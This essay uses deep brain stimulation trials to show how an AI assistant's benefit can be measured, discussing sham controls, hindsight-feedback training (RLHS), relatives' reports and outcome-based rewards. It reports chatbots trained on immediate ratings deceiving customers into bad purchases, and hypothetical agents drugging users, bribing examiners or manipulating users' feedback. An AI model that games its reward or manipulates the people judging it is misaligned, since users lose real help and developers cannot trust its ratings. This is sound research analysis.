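Trials of deep brain stimulation (DBS) for depression are a good test of what a control group adds, because the main outcome depends heavily on how patients say they feel. In most early trials, patients and doctors knew that the stimulator was on, and many patients improved. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, list one trial in which 12 of 20 patients responded within six months and another in which 6 of 7 did. Patients count as having responded if their depression score falls by a set proportion, often half.

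Trials with sham stimulation were less encouraging. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer et al., 2017) reports the largest, BROADEN. All 90 patients had electrodes in a region whose activity changes when antidepressant treatment works. For six months, 60 randomly chosen patients received current, while the other 30 had their stimulators left off. At each site, only the person who programmed the devices knew which patients were receiving current. Patients counted as responders if their average depression score over months four to six was at least 40 percent below baseline and their general functioning had not declined.

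Both groups improved. Twelve of the 60 patients who received current responded (20 percent), as did 5 of the 30 in the sham group, whose stimulators were off (17 percent). At the sham group's rate, 10 of the 60 would have responded without current, but if there had been no control group, the researchers would have attributed all 12 responses to it. They had hoped for response rates of 40 percent with current and 18.5 percent without it. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in response rates runs from −13 to 20 percentage points, so the trial nearly rules out a benefit as large as they hoped for, but not a smaller one.

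The sham patients may have improved because of the operation, the hope it gave them or the frequent contact with staff. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant unipolar and bipolar depression* (2012), an earlier study of the same region, found a modest effect of sham stimulation and attributed it mainly to improvement between the operation and the start of the sham phase.

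Bergfeld, Mantione and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Ventral Anterior Limb of the Internal Capsule*, got a clearer result from a different design. They first spent about a year adjusting the stimulators of 25 patients with depression, 10 of whom responded. Sixteen patients then entered a blinded crossover phase, with the current on for one period and off for another, in random order. Their average depression score was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off, compared with an average of 22.2 for all 25 patients before treatment.

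A crossover needs fewer patients because it compares each person with themselves. But this one mostly tested people who had already done well, since 9 of the 10 responders took part and only 7 of the 15 others did. It shows that the current was lowering depression scores in that group, but not how much it would help a new patient. Patients may also have noticed when the current stopped, and after a year of stimulation they may have reacted badly to losing it. Still, the average score without current was close to the original level, so there is no sign of a large rebound.

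| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dougherty and colleagues (2015), *A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation* | 30 patients, current or sham for 16 weeks | No significant difference |
| Bergfeld and colleagues | 16 patients, each with and without current | Much lower depression scores with current |
| Holtzheimer and colleagues | 60 patients with current, 30 with sham | 20% and 17% responded |
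| *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus* (2024) | 8 patients, each with five settings, including sham, for four weeks apiece | No consistent effect |
| *Prefrontal-bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (2025) | 26 patients, in the phase when everyone knew the current was on | 50% responded |
| Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) | 6 patients, no control group | All 6 responded |

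The trials used different brain regions, patients and definitions of response, so these figures can't fairly rank the treatments. But the most impressive response rates come from trials or phases without a sham comparison. UTHealth Houston's *Deep Brain Stimulation Offers New Hope for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2025) describes an analysis of 22 trials, 15 of which had a sham control. However, *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area* (2026) reports that randomized trials have yet to show consistent benefit.

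#### What random assignment leaves open

BROADEN's researchers also used the depression score to set the current. If a patient's score had not fallen by at least 10 percent since the previous assessment, they raised the current from 4 milliamps to 6, then to 8, and finally added a second contact. Developers who train an assistant on ratings similarly keep changing the system until the measure improves. If some settings had made patients describe the same illness more cheerfully, this procedure would have led the researchers toward those settings, and the result would have counted as a success in the comparison with sham.

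Random assignment therefore shows what caused a rating, but not whether the rating means benefit. In depression, improved mood is fairly good evidence of benefit, because low mood is a large part of the illness. It was much weaker evidence for Denys's OCD patient. A sham-controlled test would have shown that the current made her happy, which nobody doubted, but not whether she was better off while her compulsions remained.

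What a company learns from a control group also depends on what that group receives. If the control group gets a plain search page, a difference in ratings combines the effects of the assistant's help and its charm. If the control group gets an equally charming assistant that can't help, the difference comes mainly from the help. The company doesn't learn which users benefited in either case. The best estimate from BROADEN is that 2 of the 12 responders responded because of the current, but the trial's result doesn't identify them.

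### Ratings after the outcome

Users sometimes regret sending messages that an assistant wrote for them, so a company might learn more by asking for feedback after they have seen the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They tested it mainly on shopping advice. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from, but only the chatbot can see their features.

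Liang and colleagues scored how well each customer did. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a television without the required feature scored −1. A customer who bought a television with the feature received a score equal to the lowest price of any such television divided by the price they paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest television with the feature cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

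In ordinary RLHF, the customer would rate the chatbot before the television arrived. The rating would depend on the customer's forecast, which the chatbot can influence. The new method adds a simulation:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model acting as a world model simulates the result of that decision.
3. An evaluator sees the result and chooses the better of two services.
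4. Developers train the chatbot on these choices.

The difference lies in whose probabilities determine the feedback. Let s be a possible state of the world and U(s) how well the customer would do in it. After the conversation, the customer gives s a probability of b(s). The world model, which has not seen the conversation, gives it a probability of P(s). Then:

value in foresight = sum over all s of b(s) × U(s)

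value in hindsight = sum over all s of P(s) × U(s)

Suppose a television has a 20 percent chance of suiting a customer, and buying it scores 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. A dishonest chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90 percent. The customer then expects the purchase to score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the average score in hindsight is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest chatbot persuades the customer not to buy, which scores 0. Training therefore favors the lie if it uses the score the customer expects at the time of purchase, and honesty if it uses the score given after the outcome is known.

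Making the customer more optimistic does not increase the chatbot's reward, because b(s) does not appear in the hindsight formula. Liang and colleagues stress that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, but a model that is inaccurate enough can still reward bad advice. If the model estimated a 60 percent chance of a suitable television, the reward for the purchase would be 0.2, more than for the honest answer.

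#### What training on hindsight changed

Liang and colleagues used a large language model to play the customers and trained two smaller models as chatbots. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while customers' average score for their purchases fell to −0.71. When they trained it on hindsight feedback instead, the rating was 0.41, but the purchase score was 0.18. The purchase score was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model served as the world model.

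Two hundred participants then did a shopping task, each assigned one of two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
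| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants gave nearly the same ratings to a chatbot that left people worse off than buying nothing and to one that helped them. Liang and colleagues also compared individual participants' ratings with their outcomes. Higher ratings went with better outcomes for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but there was no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). The question and rating scale were the same for both chatbots, so the value of a satisfaction rating evidently depends on how developers trained the system being rated.

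The experiment tested hindsight under favorable conditions. Participants chose products in a simulated shop, where the chatbot gave prewritten answers. They learned the outcome in the same session, before they had time to grow fond of the chatbot, and the outcome was unambiguous, such as whether a television had 8K resolution.

#### Influence that lasts longer than the delay

Liang and colleagues prove that, as evaluators see more of what happens afterward, their judgments approach those of someone who has seen all of it. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. After 10 steps of hindsight, later events could still change a comparison by up to about 3.1 points, but after 50 steps the change would be less than 0.05.

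However, the proof treats the person's preferences as fixed. Hindsight corrects a false forecast, but not a change in how the user judges results. Suppose flattery adds 2 points to a user's rating on a ten-point scale, and the effect halves every week. After four weeks it adds about 0.1 points, so delaying the rating by a month removes nearly all of the effect. If attachment adds 2 points for as long as the user keeps talking to the assistant, a rating after a year of use is as inflated as one after a day. In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, the effect on people's wish for AI companionship appeared after a month of conversations, so waiting a month would not have avoided it.

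A delay also helps only if users discover what happened. A customer finds out about the television when it arrives, but if the assistant wrongly convinces a user that his partner is deceiving him, he may leave her and never learn the truth. Satisfied users may also be more likely than others to answer a survey a year later, which would inflate the average rating even if nobody's judgment had changed.

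Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the world model would need to predict both whether the user recovers his deposit and how six months of conversations with the assistant would change what he cares about. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events may need more adaptive simulations than theirs.

### Relatives and daily life

A patient's deep brain stimulation (DBS) device does not act on their spouse's brain. Relatives can also notice things that patients miss, such as talking too fast or no longer getting out of bed. In *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* (2021), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues interviewed six people with severe depression before DBS, along with four spouses and a parent who cared for them. They interviewed patients and caregivers separately so that both could speak freely, and spoke to all but one patient again nine to eleven months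 after surgery.

They describe life with the stimulator as a roller coaster. Some patients felt better after an adjustment and then relapsed. One could not stop talking after a change of settings and found it frightening. A doctor who asked for a rating at a good moment would have recorded a success, but a caregiver who had watched for months could say that the improvement did not last. Thomson and colleagues also argue that standard depression scales miss some changes that matter to patients.

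Yet caregivers share the patient's hopes. Before surgery, one said that anything had to be an improvement and that they would accept "crumbs". Afterward, another thought the treatment had worked and was "definitely transforming" the patient. The patients appear to have come from the trial reported in *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus*, whose title summarizes the blinded result. The findings do not strictly conflict, because the later interviews took place after the blinded phase, while doctors were looking for each patient's best settings. But reports from caregivers who know the stimulation is on cannot replace a comparison with sham stimulation.

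Relatives also have their own interests. A husband might prefer his wife as she was before treatment, when she was quieter, and a user's friends might resent an assistant that takes up his evenings, even if it helps him. An assistant can also influence relatives indirectly, for instance by coaching the user on what to tell his sister.

#### Better movement and a harder life

Because relatives may be biased, a company might prefer to measure what people can do. In Parkinson's disease, doctors can observe how well a patient moves, and stimulation often greatly improves movement. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 patients before surgery and 18 to 24 months after. Their movement, daily activities and quality of life improved, and their cognitive abilities did not change significantly. But their social adjustment, meaning how they managed at work,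 in their families and in relationships, did not improve. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before surgery went back to work.

Agid and colleagues described the same contrast in a paper subtitled "the doctor is happy, the patient less so?" (*Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease*, 2006). These patients' complaints were evidence about parts of life that the movement scale does not cover. A doctor who measured only movement would have counted the patients as successes and might have dismissed their complaints as ingratitude or low mood.

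The more recent *Subthalamic Stimulation Improves Short-Term Satisfaction with Life and Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* found a similar pattern. Patients' depression and anxiety eased after surgery, but they became no more satisfied with their psychological health, social relations, leisure or life as a whole. The researchers suggest that the improvement may have been too small to satisfy patients, or that unmeasured problems, such as apathy and impulsivity, mattered more.

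These findings don't prove that surgery caused the social problems, because Schüpbach and colleagues had no control group and Parkinson's disease strains marriages and careers even without surgery. A small randomized trial, *Tackling psychosocial maladjustment in Parkinson's disease patients following subthalamic deep-brain stimulation*, suggests that such problems are partly preventable. Two years after surgery, they persisted in 8 of 10 patients who received usual care, but in only 1 of 7 who also took part in a psychological education program. The program changed how patients coped with life after surgery, which a test of movement would not have recorded.

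Objective measures of an assistant's help can also miss effects that matter to the user. A man may recover his deposit after six months of arguments that the assistant encouraged, but lose a friendship with his landlord that he valued more than the money. A record of the recovered deposit would be accurate but would overstate how much the assistant had helped him. Satisfaction ratings can alert the company to effects like this that it did not think to measure.

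### Brain activity and devices that adjust themselves

Researchers are also looking for signs of depression in the brain, which could be useful if a patient's account is unreliable. The 2025 study of 26 patients, led by Linbin Wang of the University of Cambridge, recorded activity in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region involved in anxiety. According to HealthDay's *deep brain stimulation shows promise treating depression*, patients with more theta-frequency activity tended to be more depressed and anxious. Stimulation reduced theta activity, and the reduction correlated with improvements in their symptoms.

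A marker like this does not depend on politeness or a wish to please the doctor. But the researchers checked it against depression scores, so it is only as good as those scores were at the time. More importantly, the stimulator acts on the same activity it would measure. Theta activity could fall because the depression has eased, or because the current has disrupted the rhythm without easing the depression.

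A device that adjusts itself makes this problem worse. In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University presented DeepAxtiv, an implant for depression that other treatments have not relieved. Zou (2026) describes its three parts in a Chinese-language report, *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破*. One chooses the best site for each patient's electrodes, another turns the patient's brain state into a numerical index, and the third works out which stimulation settings should improve that index. The index plays much the same role for this device as a reward model does for an AI assistant.

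Suppose a depressed patient's index is 10 and doctors want it lower. At one setting, the index falls to 6 and the patient's score in a blinded interview falls from 30 to 15. At another, the index falls to 3, but the interview score falls only to 27, because the current mostly suppresses the signal the device measures. A device that minimized the index would use the second setting, which helps the patient less. Doctors could detect the error by repeating the interviews, or by recording another marker the device never uses to adjust itself.

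The Zhejiang team's results do not show whether this has happened. All six patients responded, five went into remission, and the treatment took effect within one to eight weeks. Zou cites research putting the average response rate to DBS at about 54 percent. If that were DeepAxtiv's true rate, all six patients would respond only about one time in 40, so luck is not the most likely explanation. But Inside BCI notes that the study had no control group or published paper, and that the team ran it themselves. Hope, close attention or a favorable choice of patients could have raised the response rate. One outside expert told Zou that the team should also test what each of the system's three parts contributes.

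A marker's meaning may also change over time. *A Brain 'Pacemaker' Could Be in Your Future* (Prada, 2026) reports a study in monkeys in which stimulation appeared to remodel white matter, the fibers that connect brain regions. The stimulation increased the fatty coating around fibers in circuits related to mood and changed connections across several networks. If this also happens in people, doctors could not assume that a marker checked in the first month would mean the same thing two years later.

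### Rewarding outcomes directly

If outcomes are better evidence than ratings, developers might train systems on outcomes instead. David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed something like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience in the world, which offers many measurable quantities to use as rewards. The reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

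In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network chooses and combines these measurements to suit the user's goal. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so that it can correct a poor choice of measurements. They describe this as optimization at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements below it. Silver has argued that such a system would not cover the world in paper clips, because it would detect people's distress and change what it was optimizing. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

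Steven Byrnes (2025) objects in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable enough agent could exploit any of these rewards. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, increase sleep by drugging the user, or improve exam results by bribing the examiner. He argues that adding human feedback does not help, because the agent could force people to give positive feedback or change them so that they do. Letting feedback choose among a hundred measurements does not help either if every possible combination rewards something dangerous.

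Like Hibbard, Silver relies on the system's understanding of human distress, and Byrnes's answer is close to Yudkowsky's. Byrnes is right that nothing in Silver's proposal stops an agent from changing the user whose satisfaction is the top-level goal. But his most striking examples assume an agent that can act freely and plan around its developers' attempts to correct it. He accepts that, for now, developers can watch what a system does, fix the reward and try again.

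Current systems could exploit such a reward in more ordinary ways. A fitness assistant could talk a user with an injured knee into walking farther. Feedback can also make the choice of measurements worse. Suppose a language tutor's strict lessons score 0.8 for exam results and 0.4 for time spent practicing, while its chatty lessons score 0.5 and 0.9. If exams have 80 percent of the weight, the reward is 0.72 for strict lessons and 0.58 for chatty ones. But the user enjoys the chatty lessons more, so his feedback gradually reduces the weight on exams to 50 percent. The reward is then 0.60 for strict lessons and 0.70 for chatty ones. Every measurement is still accurate, but the user's feedback has changed the weights so that the tutor gets a higher reward for lessons that teach him less.

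Developers could avoid this by fixing the weight on exams in advance, but they would then ignore a user who really prefers conversation to grammar. Byrnes also considers rewarding only short-term results, which would make elaborate manipulation less worthwhile. He notes that this gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want, and he finds the related method MONA too limiting.

An outcome also becomes less useful as a test when developers use it as a reward, as thumbs ratings did for OpenAI. A company that trains an AI tutor on one exam should judge it by another exam not used in training or in choosing between versions.

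### Choosing and combining signals

| Signal | What it measures | How the system could still affect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of a conversation | How the user feels and what he expects | Flattery, false promises, a better mood | Whatever happens later |
| Rating after the outcome | The user's verdict on the result | Attachment or changed standards that last | Harm he never discovers, and users who have left |
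| Rating after a break or with the stimulator off | Whether approval survives without the immediate influence | Lasting beliefs and habits | Benefits that end when use ends |
| Difference in ratings from a control group | What the system caused on average | Anything that raises ratings without helping | Which people benefited |
| Relative's report | Changes that other people can see | Charming the relative or coaching the user | Private feelings |
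| Work, money or movement | One specific change in the person's life | Improving that measure at the expense of others | Whatever nobody chose to measure |
| Brain or body marker | A state that usually accompanies illness or health | Acting on the marker directly | Whether the usual link still holds |

A company could combine a rating that the assistant may have inflated with an outcome that the assistant does not control. Suppose 2,000 tenants are trying to recover deposits from their landlords. The company randomly gives half of them its assistant and the other half a written guide, and asks everyone for a rating when they finish. Six months later, with the tenants' consent, it asks the organization that holds the deposits which tenants got their money back. It counts every tenant it assigned, including those who gave up after a day, so that the assistant can't look better by driving away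 people with difficult cases.

| Result | Assistant | Written guide |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a high rating | 850 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Recovered the deposit | 460 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Recovered it, among those who gave a high rating | 400 of 850 (47%) | 320 of 600 (53%) |
| Recovered it, among everyone else | 60 of 150 (40%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The assistant leads by 25 percentage points in ratings but by only 6 in deposits recovered, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 10 for the deposit difference. The assistant helped, but much less than its ratings suggest. Its ratings are also weak evidence of who recovered a deposit, with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, compared with 1.7 for the guide's ratings. The best estimate is that the assistant enabled 60 more tenants to recover their money, but the company cannot tell which of the 460 they were.

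These results could help the company interpret ratings from the guide's other users, whose deposits it cannot check, but they would be much less useful for the assistant. Among the assistant's users, 87 percent of the tenants who recovered their deposits gave a high rating, as did 83 percent of those who did not. With such a small gap, an increase in high ratings from 85 to 87 percent would imply that every user had recovered their deposit. The company would do better to check the deposits of another random sample.

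Deposit recovery is also an incomplete measure of good advice, because the best advice to a tenant who has wrecked the flat may be to drop the claim. The company could therefore ask an independent housing adviser, who does not see the ratings, to read a random sample of conversations with the 540 assistant users who recovered nothing. Suppose the adviser finds that the advice was sound for 40 percent of those who gave a high rating and 20 percent of the others. About 198 of the 540, or 37 percent, would then have received sound advice. A high rating from such a tenant raises the probability of sound advice only from 37 to 40 percent, but a low rating reduces it to 20 percent. When the company looks for bad advice to correct, it should start with the low-rated conversations. It should also keep the deposit records and the adviser's verdicts out of training, so that it can use the same checks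 on the next version.
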